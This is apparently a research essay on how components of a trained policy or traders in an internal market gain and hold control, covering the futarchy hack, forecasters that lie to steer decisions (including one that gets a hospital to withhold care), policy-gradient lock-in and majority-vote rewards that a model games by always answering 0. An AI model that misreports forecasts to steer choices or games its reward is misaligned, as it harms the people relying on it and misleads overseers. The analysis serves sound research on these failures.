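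A comment on *Futarchy Fix* explains how a rich trader who dislikes a policy can abuse the refunds. The trader bets heavily that the policy would be a disaster, the price falls, and the government rejects the policy. The trader then gets the money back and can do the same next time. Researchers who work on logical inductors call this the futarchy hack. One wealthy trader can use it to make an agent choose $5 over $10 indefinitely, by repeatedly betting that taking the $10 would be worthless.

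A could use the hack to keep the agent going left. Suppose left succeeds half the time and right always succeeds, so their average rewards are 0.5 and 1 as before. Both traders price left correctly at 0.5. B also prices right correctly, but A claims that right would succeed only 10% of the time. The price of right is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, so the agent goes left. A's bets on left were fair and its bets on right are returned, so on average it loses nothing.

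If the agent went right even once, it would succeed, and A's share would fall from 60% to 13%. The price of right would then be 0.88 in the next round, and the agent would keep going right. The hack therefore works only as long as the agent never tries the action that A has misrepresented. Unlike steering a bet on the action itself, the hack doesn't make A richer, but it lets A keep its control without risking its wealth on whether going right would succeed.

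A related problem appears in Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory. The theory treats actions as self-fulfilling beliefs rather than as a separate category. For example, a robot's motor might run exactly when the robot believes it will. A belief here is a function that takes the probabilities the agent might settle on and returns the probabilities that would then be correct. The agent must settle on a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the function leaves unchanged, and it picks the fixed point with the highest expected utility. An agent can combine several such functions in a weighted average, and Demski treats the weights as wealth.

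Demski questions whether the agent could learn what it controls. Suppose that the motor runs with the probability p that the robot assigns to it, and that the robot wants it to run. One trader describes this correctly. Another, with a share w of the wealth, claims that the motor runs with only half the assigned probability. The combined function turns p into (1 − w/2)p, whose only fixed point is zero, so the robot assigns probability zero and the motor stays off. Both traders predict this, so the mistaken one loses nothing, however often the situation recurs. In this example any positive share keeps the motor off, although with other motors the mistaken trader might need a large share.

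Demski expects learning to work better for fixed points that attract. Near such a point, the world ends up closer to it than the agent's probability was, so traders who push towards it make money. But an attractive fixed point can be a terrible outcome. Demski gives the example of a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their numbers. Demski presents these arguments as grounds for pessimism, not as a proof. A reviewer of the essay was more hopeful and sketched a case in which an agent restricted to attractive fixed points does learn which of two systems it controls.

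*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) applies the same idea to human psychology. Someone who might train for a race can learn from evidence how much training improves their chance of winning, but not how likely they are to train, because any probability they assign could be self-fulfilling. Old habits and self-image help set that probability, so a bad habit can persist partly because the person expects it to. The essay proposes that "drives", forces that pull up beliefs in good outcomes such as winning, would also pull up the probability of training, and so play the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning. The proposal is still informal, and the essay lists getting stuck in a poor equilibrium as an open problem.

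### Why an indifferent forecaster may lie

In the futarchy hack, a trader misprices an action because it prefers another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) discusses forecasters who care only about their own accuracy scores and still have a reason to mislead. Its central example comes from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants to succeed and can take one of two actions. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero.

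If the forecaster is honest about both actions, the decision maker takes the first, and the forecaster's average score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the second. The forecaster's average score then rises to −0.56, because it told the truth about the second action, whose result is easier to predict. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first action. Lying raises the score more when the worse action is more predictable. If the second action succeeded only 20% of the time, a similar lie would raise the average to −0.50.

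Hudson also describes a hospital deciding whether to give a group of patients extra care. Without it 90% of them die, and with it 20% do. Under the same scoring rule, honest forecasts would lead the hospital to give the care, and the forecaster would average −0.50. By falsely claiming that care would raise the death rate above 90%, the forecaster can get the hospital to withhold it and average −0.33. The forecaster scores higher because the patients' outcomes are easier to predict without care, not because it prefers that they die.

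A trader can also have private reasons to favour one action. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks A's figure should be 70% and agrees with B's. The expert can profit only by improving the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has an incentive to push the forecast for B below 70%, even though B is the better choice.

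### Randomised decisions and zero-sum scores

Chen, Kash and colleagues remove this incentive by making the decision partly random. The decision maker gives every action some chance, draws one, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action drawn. If an action with a 1% chance is drawn, the score is multiplied by 100. This offsets how rarely the action is drawn, so the forecaster's expected score is the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, whatever their probabilities. Lying about the first action in Hudson's example would now lower the forecaster's expected score by 0.22, even if the decision maker took that action only once in a thousand times.

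They also proved that no scoring rule gives every expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. The decision maker must therefore be willing to take actions that every expert predicts will be terrible. As the probability of these actions shrinks, the scores for them grow, and the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require enormous amounts of data. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that randomising destroys futarchy's value as a way of making decisions.

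Hudson's own solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If they all know the true probabilities, a switch to a more predictable action raises everyone's accuracy equally, so no forecaster gains by causing the switch. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it, so a single forecaster can't block a good action by making it look bad. If a forecaster makes a bad action look good, the decision maker may take it and expose the false forecast. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium of this game, without randomising. Among symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can achieve this.

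The main restriction is that the forecasters must share the same beliefs. Suppose one of them knows nothing and always says 50%, and the decision maker averages the two forecasts for each action. The ignorant forecaster scores −0.69 whatever happens. An informed rival ties with it if honest, but wins by 0.13 if it uses the earlier lie to get the second action chosen. Hudson leaves open the case where forecasters have different information, which is the usual case in an internal market, since subagents trade because they disagree.

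Zero-sum scoring also works only for forecasters who have no influence except through their forecasts. If A can pick the action while B still gives left a probability of 0.2, A outscores B by an average of 1.15 per round. B can close the gap only by learning who controls the action.

Hudson tested the zero-sum scheme by training small networks to predict the results of eight possible actions, with a simulated decision maker acting on the predictions. Without the scheme, predictions for the actions actually taken became very accurate, but accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Zero-sum training avoided both problems and removed manipulation that a network had already learned. Without it, manipulation compounded, because the worse a network's prediction for an action was, the more the network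 gained by steering the decision maker away from that action. But Hudson deliberately built in this incentive by letting the training signal pass through the decision maker's choice, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create one.

### The market beside the policy gradient

A policy component's influence changes by nearly the same formula as a trader's wealth.

| | Bets on the agent's own action | Conditional bets on each action's reward | Policy gradient |
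|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Wealth | Wealth | The component's logit |
| What settles it | Which action the agent takes | The reward for that action | The reward for that action |
| What the subagents control | The result of the bet | Which bets count | Which actions earn a reward |
| What happens to untaken actions | Bets on them lose | The market refunds bets on them | They earn no reward, and rare actions get larger updates when they occur |

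The first and last columns match most closely. If every trader stakes only a fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends, each trader's share of the wealth changes by λ(r_i − w_i), where r_i is the responsibility from the mixture policy. A policy gradient changes a component's logit by αR(r_i − w_i), so λ plays the role of the step size α. The only other differences are that the policy gradient includes the reward R and changes a logit rather than a share.

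A market in the agent's own actions therefore behaves like a policy gradient in which every action earns a reward of 1. With the real rewards, 0.5 for left and 1 for right, A's logit falls by 0.084 on average, even though the policy usually goes left, as A prefers. Going left wins A's bet, but it can't raise the reward for left to match the reward for right. An outside reward can thus reduce the influence of the component in control, whereas the market reinforces A whenever A brings about the action it bet on. Outside rewards protect less against this when the policy's own choices help to set them.

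Which component picks the action also matters in reinforcement learning. Suppose A alone picks the actions during training, but the update is computed as if they came from the mixture. Without a baseline, A's logit rises by 0.078 on average, although A is the worse component. The usual off-policy correction restores the average to −0.084. In this example, subtracting the baseline of 0.69 would also make the average negative, at −0.06. The market's flaw can therefore reappear in a policy gradient, but only if the update treats one component's choices as the whole policy's.

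The policy gradient treats untaken actions much as the randomised decision market does. Chen, Kash and colleagues divide a score by the probability of the action, and the responsibility in the policy-gradient formula also has that probability in its denominator. The futarchy hack has no direct counterpart in the policy gradient, because a component doesn't price the actions it doesn't take and so can't misprice them.

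As a comment on *Futarchy Fix* points out, the hack has a counterpart in methods that estimate the value of each action and always take the highest-rated one. If such a method wrongly rates a good action as worthless and never tries it, it will never get the evidence to correct the mistake, even if no trader is lying.

The same comment suggests a market modelled on EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which only the chosen option's result is visible. Investors put money behind policies instead of predictions, and the agent picks a policy with probability proportional to the money behind it. The backers of the chosen policy then pay the backers of the others according to how far its result fell short of the best possible. A rich investor can no longer suppress a policy for free, but investing becomes risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen. The commenter would keep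 conditional markets only to reduce this randomness, as a baseline does in a policy gradient. If prices were used strictly as a baseline, a dishonest price would make individual updates noisier without changing their average direction.

Dividing by an action's probability corrects for rarity only on average over many samples. When one component has nearly all the control, the policy may never sample the alternative during training, in which case the rare, large update that would offset the many small ones does not occur.

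## How training can settle on a worse component

On average, a policy gradient reduces the influence of any component that earns less than the policy as a whole. But the result of a single training run depends on which actions it samples. The fourth premise of the argument for control, that credit does not depend on whether another component would have earned more, holds for each single update. A run that keeps sampling a worse component might therefore keep strengthening it.

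The simplest setting for testing this is a bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly faces the same one-step choice. Each action can stand for a component. We then always know which component acted, so responsibility is either 1 or 0, and a component's merit is its action's average reward minus the policy's. Components can't specialise in different situations or improve with practice, and the rewards are correct and come from outside. If training still settles on a worse component, the cause must be the update rule or chance.

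### A faster update

A plain policy gradient is slow to promote a rare component. One that starts with 1% of the control needs about 54/d units of time to reach half, where d is its advantage in average reward over a single rival. The natural policy gradient removes most of this wait. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the logits alter the action probabilities. When a policy is nearly certain, its probabilities barely respond to its logits, and the correction makes the steps larger to compensate. For a softmax policy the result is simple. After action a earns reward R, its logit changes by

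α · (R − b) / π(a)

and the other logits stay where they are.

Averaged over many draws, the division by π(a) exactly offsets how rarely the policy takes the action, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its action's reward minus the baseline, however small the action's share. With two actions, the gap between the logits grows at the rate d, and the better action's share w follows dw/dt = w(1 − w)d. This is the replicator equation and the selection term that Fabbricatore and Palyulin derive. With the division, a component that starts at 1% reaches 50% after ln(99)/d, or about 4.6/d. If the program habit in the arithmetic case started at 1%, it would need about 1,500 updates at a step size of 0.01 instead of 18,000.

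Mei and colleagues prove that the natural gradient's advantage over the plain gradient is general when the gradients are exact. The gap to the best possible reward shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, t, under the natural gradient, but only in proportion to 1/t under the plain gradient.

Exact gradients require the average reward of every action, but a real run provides rewards only for the actions the policy samples. So a component with 99% of the control gets one step after another of roughly ordinary size, while a component with 1% gets a step a hundred times as large, but only if the policy samples it.

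### Committal behaviour

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen without the large step. In the paper's smallest bandit, one action always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the baseline is −1. Subtracting the baseline adds 1 to every reward, so the better action gets 2 and the worse one gets 1. Both values are positive, so every update strengthens whichever action the policy has just taken. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour, because the policy becomes more likely to repeat that action, whether or not it is the better one.

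The average update still favours the better action. If that action has probability p, drawing it widens the gap between the two logits by 2α/p in its favour, and drawing the worse action narrows the gap by α/(1 − p). Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average 2α − α = α per update. But if a run draws the worse action a few times in a row, p falls and the worse action becomes more likely to be drawn again.

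Chung and colleagues did 100 runs of 200 updates at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the worse action in 5% of runs with the smallest steps, 14% with the middle ones and 22% with the largest. Larger steps made the policy settle sooner, whether on the right action or the wrong one.

Some of these runs would not have recovered even with more training. Each draw of the worse action moves the gap by at least α, so p shrinks by at least a constant factor. The successive values of p therefore have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that the run never draws the better action again. Chung and colleagues give a lower bound for this probability. If the better action starts at 10% and the step size is 0.1, the bound implies at least a 30% chance that the run never draws it.

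The result is lock-in, a state in which a worse component has nearly all the control and the policy samples the alternatives too rarely for them to recover. The average update is still correct. If p is one in a million, a single draw of the better action would move the gap by 2,000,000α and undo the lock-in. The average is correct because it includes this large update, even though it occurs in almost no runs.

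When rewards are never negative, leaving out the baseline can have the same effect as a baseline of −1, which nobody would choose for this problem. In the arithmetic case, under the natural gradient without a baseline, each right answer in prose would strengthen prose, and its wrong answers, 40% of the total, would not weaken it.

### The choice of baseline

In the two-action problem, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents lock-in, because drawing the better action strengthens it and drawing the worse action weakens it. The policy's average reward lies in this range.

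Baselines are usually used to reduce the variance of the updates, and Chung and colleagues asked whether variance explains the failures. In this problem the baseline with the least variance is 1 − p, which makes every update move the gap by exactly α. Raising or lowering that baseline by the same amount produces the same variance. A change of less than 1 in either direction still leads to the better action. Lowering the baseline by more than 1 can cause lock-in, while raising it by 1 or more does not, although the policy may fall back after improving. Variance can't explain the failures, because two baselines with identical variance can have different outcomes. The outcome depends on which draws the baseline turns into gains and which into losses.

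With three actions, training can settle on a worse action even with the minimum-variance baseline. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the policy with about 0.6% on the best action, 12% on the second and 88% on the worst. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. Some runs ended on the second action with the minimum-variance baseline and with a baseline 0.5 lower. Every run reached the best action with a baseline 0.5 higher than the minimum-variance one, or with the policy's average reward as the baseline.

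For the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards in which each action's weight is 1/π(a), so the rarest action counts most. Suppose training has made the worst action rare, and the policy now picks the best action 10% of the time, the second-best 89% and the worst 1%. This baseline is then about 0.10, because the worst action has most of the weight. A draw of the second-best action counts as +0.60 and strengthens that action, although a better one is available. If the baseline were instead the policy's average reward, 0.72, the same draw would count as −0.02 and slightly weaken the second-best action.

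Chung and colleagues prove that any baseline between the two best rewards, here 0.7 and 1, leads to the best action with probability 1. Despite its higher variance, this "gap baseline" raises the best action's probability at every step, whichever action the policy draws. But choosing one requires knowing roughly what the best action's reward is, which training is supposed to find out. The policy's average reward is easier to estimate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which using that average as the baseline restores convergence to the best action under the natural gradient, with step sizes that shrink over time.

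The baseline also affects learning in longer tasks. Chung and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of four rooms. The two rooms next to the start had goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room had a goal worth 1. Lower baselines made the policy lose its randomness sooner and tended to leave it stuck. With the minimum-variance baseline lowered by 1, the agent settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. The agent earned more with higher baselines, though its policy did not fully converge on the best route. The experiment used exact action values, which a real agent would have to estimate.

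Trainers of language models commonly subtract the mean reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, which removes this cause of lock-in. If every answer in a group comes from one component and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the component gains no reinforcement. However, the group also doesn't reinforce a better component that produced none of its answers.

### The committal rate

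Mei and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity that can be calculated for any update rule. The committal rate measures how fast the total probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks when a run draws the same action a at every step. It is the largest power κ for which t^κ · (1 − π(a)) stays bounded as the number of steps t grows. The rate is 1 if the remaining probability falls like 1/t, 2 if it falls like 1/t², and infinite if it falls exponentially.

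The main theorem is that an update rule can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The chance of drawing the same action forever is the product of its probabilities at every step, which stays above zero if the probabilities of drawing any other action have a finite sum. The sum of 1/t² never exceeds 1.65, so at a committal rate of 2 a run may never draw another action. The sum of 1/t grows slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million steps, but it has no limit, so at a rate of 1 the run must eventually draw another action.

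| Update rule, with positive rewards | Probability left for other actions if a worse action keeps coming up | Committal rate for that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Falls like 1/t | 1 | Reaches the best action |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Falls exponentially | Infinite | May lock in a worse action |
| Natural gradient, gap baseline | Rises | 0 | Reaches the best action |
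| Natural gradient, baseline above every reward | Rises | 0 | Never settles |

The plain policy gradient passes because each step for the chosen action contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the action approaches certainty. This factor contributes to the slow growth of rare components, but also stops a dominant component from excluding them completely. As the last row shows, a low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient. With a baseline above every reward, each update makes the drawn action less likely, so the policy never settles.

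To converge on the best action faster than 1/t, an update rule needs a committal rate above 1 for that action. If it commits equally fast to some worse action, it can also settle permanently on that one. Mei and colleagues prove that such a rule cannot both be guaranteed to reach the best action and have any chance of converging faster than 1/t. The proof assumes that no sequence of draws raises the best action's probability more than drawing that action every time. A gap baseline avoids this trade-off between speed and certainty because it commits quickly to the best action and not at all to the others, but it needs information that the draws alone don't supply.

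Results in reinforcement learning often vary widely with the random seed. Mei and colleagues argue that some seeds will inevitably fail, because popular methods such as PPO derive from the natural gradient. This is plausible but not established. PPO normally subtracts an estimate of the average reward and limits how far each update can move the policy, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of such limits open. Their theorems also assume that each action gives the same reward every time.

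### Certain to arrive, but perhaps not in time

The plain policy gradient does better than the early theory suggested. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that it reaches the best action with probability 1 if the step size is small enough. In *Small steps no more* (2024), Mei, Dai and colleagues then proved the same for any constant step size.

The proof first rules out permanent lock-in by showing that a run must keep drawing at least two actions forever. Suppose instead that a run drew only one action from some point on. Any action drawn only finitely often has probabilities that sum to a finite total over the whole run. Between draws, its logit changes in proportion to those probabilities, so its logit would stay bounded. The dominant action's logit changes in proportion to the combined probability of the other actions, so it would stay bounded too. Every action's probability would then stay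 above some fixed positive value, and the run would have to draw all of them again, which contradicts the supposition.

In the long run, the worst of the recurring actions earns less than the policy's average reward, so its logit drifts down, and over enough time this drift outweighs the noise. Once that action is ruled out, the same reasoning applies to the next-worst, and so on until one action remains. A further argument shows that the best action must recur, so it is the one that remains.

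The theorem covers a single situation that repeats for ever, a finite number of actions with separate logits, and bounded rewards with no exact ties. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to actions that share parameters through a list of features, if the features meet certain conditions. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove the result for a continuous-time model. Under these conditions, controlling actions during training is not enough to keep a worse component in control for ever.

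None of these convergence theorems limits how long convergence can take, however. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward after a million updates, and at 1,000, three were. One run at a step size of 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered, as the theorem predicts.

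If the program habit's share had fallen to one in a million, the formula behind the figure of 54/d implies that it would need about 170 million updates at a step size of 0.01 to regain half the control. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that in some problems the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting share.

They also found, to their surprise, that subtracting the average reward as a baseline made recovery slower. They started the best of ten actions at a probability of 2% or 3%. When a policy is stuck on a mediocre action, its average reward is close to that action's reward, so a rare draw of the best action gets only a small advantage. A baseline that guards against lock-in can therefore slow recovery once a policy is nearly locked in.

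Long delays can occur even when all actions start with equal shares. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers a best action with reward 1, a runner-up with slightly less, and many others with reward 0, all with equal starting shares. As the poor actions lose ground, the two good ones gain, and whichever is ahead gains faster. By the time the poor actions are negligible, one of the two good actions has nearly all the control, and which one it is depends largely on noise. The same thing happens to the tied components X and Y in the mixture model, but in Lattimore's example one of the two is better.

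Lattimore proves that the effect persists over a very long horizon unless the step size is at most of the order of the squared gap between the two best rewards. With two actions, a step size just below the gap is small enough to avoid the effect. For a gap of 0.01, these limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, constants aside. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation, but simulations of the ordinary algorithm show the same effect. The policy loses little reward at each step because the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, but the two might behave differently outside training, as with X and Y.

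The available guarantees for finite runs are too weak to rule out such delays. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a limit on the total reward the ordinary algorithm loses when its steps are small enough. For this limit to apply with ten actions, a reward gap of 0.01 between the best two, a gap of 1 between the best and worst, and a million updates, the step size must be about 0.00000005 or less. A million such steps could not move any logit by more than about 0.05, so the policy would barely change.

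Jia and Ouyang's guarantee allows step sizes up to 0.002 in the same example with unit noise, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. At a step size of 0.001, the bound exceeds 10²⁴, far more than the maximum possible loss over a million updates. The true loss may be much smaller than either bound.

### Mediocre components that get ahead

All these failures depend partly on chance, but Shang and colleagues show that a policy can keep producing a mediocre output for a very long time even when every gradient is exact.

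In the earlier example, the best, decent and poor components earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and start with 5%, 70% and 25% of the control. With exact updates at a step size of 0.01, the best component's share falls to 3% after about 4,700 updates and matches the decent component's only after about 20,000. The decent component's higher reward causes a tenfold delay, because if it earned 0.1, like the poor one, the best component would reach half the control after about 2,000 updates.

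Policy gradients compare a component's reward with the policy's average, and the best component hardly affects that average while its share is small. The decent component has positive merit as long as the poor one keeps the average low. Once the decent component has nearly all the control, the average is close to its own reward, its merit is close to zero, and every logit almost stops changing. The fourth premise therefore holds in the sense that a component's credit depends on what the other components earn, but only in proportion to how much control they have.

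Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let s be the best output's starting probability. If s is small enough compared with the mediocre output's probability, the best output keeps becoming less likely until the mediocre one is nearly certain. The policy then takes at least on the order of s^(−14/13) time to move away from the mediocre output. If the mediocre output instead had the lowest reward, the whole process would take at most on the order of 1/s. The difference between these times grows without limit as s shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. Lowering s from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the lower bound by about 1,700 and the upper bound by 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees a long extra delay mainly where training would be slow anyway, although the real delay may exceed the bound.

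In controlled experiments, the best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and it stalled for longer when the best output started out rarer. When the mediocre output instead earned −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. Sampled gradients produced similar results.

The delay also depends on how similar the outputs are. If the features of the mediocre and best outputs point in opposing directions, strengthening one output weakens the other, and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features overlap, strengthening the mediocre output can also strengthen the best one, and the attraction to the mediocre output may do no harm.

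An inaccurate reward can therefore train a policy faster than an accurate one. Scoring a mediocre output too low can help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that output. Scoring a common bad output as mediocre can stall training, even if the best output still has the highest score. Mistakes about outputs that score below the policy's starting average usually matter little, since training doesn't make those outputs more likely.

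Shang and colleagues used this to assess reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The standard test counts how often a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Their version ignores such a mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and their test usually predicted the gain from training more accurately than the standard one. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

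### Partial credit

The same reasoning applies to partial credit, which trainers often give because complete successes are rare at first. Suppose a task has two requirements, and 60% of a model's answers meet only the easier one, 2% meet both and the rest meet neither. If each requirement earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.32. If each kind of answer is treated as a component, the average credit is 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 for the half-right answers and 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014 for the fully right ones, so the half-right answers gain influence about eight times as fast. If only fully right answers earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.02 and the half-right answers lose influence from the start.

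Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained the model with one of two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, it could learn only that constraint from partial credit, but it learned both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

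With some unequal pairs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from until it produces a complete success, and learning the easier constraint may sometimes make the harder one easier to learn. Starting probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether a half-right component will hold back a better one.

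## Rewards that depend on what the policy already does

In the arithmetic case and the bandits, the reward came from outside the policy, so how much control a component had did not change what its actions earned. Some methods for training language models lack this safeguard because they have no answer key and instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. A component that controls enough of the answers also determines which answers earn a reward, much as a subagent can win a bet by steering the action it bet on.

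### Majority vote as a reward

A majority-vote reward goes to answers that agree with the most common answer among the model's own samples. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses it to train a model on the very questions it has to answer. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

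1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. A policy-gradient update, using 32 of the responses, strengthens those that earned more than the group's average.
5. The updated model answers the question again, and its new answers produce a new label.

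The method can work surprisingly well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of unreliable rewards. In one, test-time reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US high-school competition.

At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the model's mistakes are scattered, most rewards can still be correct even if the label is wrong. For example, suppose 20% of the responses give the most common answer, which is wrong but is used as the label, 5% give the right answer, and the other 75% make various other mistakes. Those 75% still correctly receive no reward.

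### A correct answer in the minority

The damage is greater when wrong responses give the same answer. If a question has two possible answers and each response is correct with probability 0.4, the correct answer wins a majority among five responses only 32% of the time.

A correct response earns a reward if at least two of the other four are also correct, which happens with probability 0.52. A wrong response earns one if at least two of the other four are also wrong, which happens with probability 0.82. If each answer counts as a component, the correct one has a merit of 0.6 × (0.52 − 0.82) = −0.18, so it loses influence on average. If responses were graded against an answer key instead, its merit would be +0.6.

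The correct answer's reward falls as its share of responses falls. At a 30% share, it wins the vote 16% of the time. At 20%, it wins only 6% of the time, and a correct response earns an average of 0.18 instead of 0.52. Using more responses per vote makes the correct answer win even less often here, because larger votes identify the more common answer more reliably. With 64 responses, an answer with a 40% share wins only about 5% of the time.

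The bias towards the more common answer is stronger than in the betting market. If each vote had only one response, every response would match its own label and earn a reward of 1. This is equivalent to the betting market in which the agent samples its action from the prices, and each trader's expected share stays the same. With five responses per vote, the more common answer gains share on average.

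The method can help on questions that the model usually gets wrong, because a correct answer with a 40% share still wins if two wrong answers have 30% each. But the most common answer is often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, and on 73% of those in AIME 2024. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Majority voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

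A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much probability the correct answer loses. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, shows that with a fixed reference model, a wrong majority pushes the correct answer below its starting probability, but extra updates alone do not drive it to zero. Its final probability may still be very low. Suppose the wrong answer always wins the vote. Under the earlier formula, in which final shares are proportional to starting shares times exp(reward / β), a correct answer that starts at 40% ends at 20% with β = 1 and at 0.003% with β = 0.1.

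### A race between close answers

When two answers start close together, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability of each outcome. Near a tie, the average update widens any gap between the two leading answers, while the randomness of the votes moves the gap in either direction. Early random changes matter most because later updates magnify them. The runner-up wins if the accumulated noise exceeds its initial deficit. If each answer has its own logit and the steps are small, this probability is

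P(runner-up wins) = P(Y > g / (σ√η))

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the logits, η is the step size, and σ measures the noise of the votes.

For two answers and votes of five, with the group's average reward as the baseline, σ is about 0.54. At a step size of 0.1, an answer that starts at 48% then has about a 32% chance of winning, and one that starts at 40% has about a 1% chance, regardless of which answer is correct.

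In a network the answers share weights, so an update that weakens an unpopular answer can also weaken one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between answers before training and used them to simulate each run. They then trained three models, each on 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options. Their forecasts of whether the initial leader would win were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, by 0.057 to 0.084 in Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast). The simpler formula, which leaves out the links, failed unless they increased its step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

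In the sets of questions that Hwang and colleagues kept training on for 300 steps, one answer reached 95% of the probability on 1,792 questions, and no other answer ever overtook it. The reward does nothing to counteract this lock-in, since a rare correct answer earns nothing even when the policy samples it.

The forecasts use only measurements from before training, so they could show where a few correct labels would help most. But Hwang and colleagues studied single-letter answers without long reasoning, and their training had no clipping or penalty for moving away from the starting model.

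### Early gains and later collapse

Over longer training, agreement can keep rising after accuracy has stopped. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority-vote rewards and, separately, with the correct answers. Agreement among the responses rose much faster under majority vote and reached its ceiling at around step 125, when accuracy levelled off too. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22%, compared with 63% after training on the correct answers. The 63% may partly reflect memorised answers, but memorisation does not easily explain why the majority-vote gains ended early.

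In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 questions each. Majority vote produced lasting improvement only in models that had already had extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged, and it ended up answering 0 to every question. In two responses from step 846, the reasoning still contains the right answer, but the final answer is 0.

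Always answering 0 earns the maximum reward, because every response agrees and so receives 1. A component can therefore earn the full reward by controlling only the last few words of each response. Two responses are too few to show how often the model still reasoned correctly, but they do show that final answers can stop following from the reasoning before the reasoning itself fails.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall across several rewards that come from the model itself, including rewards for confidence. They prove that such rewards concentrate the model's existing preferences, which helps if its most likely answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report that even the study's most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the fraction of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48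 within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

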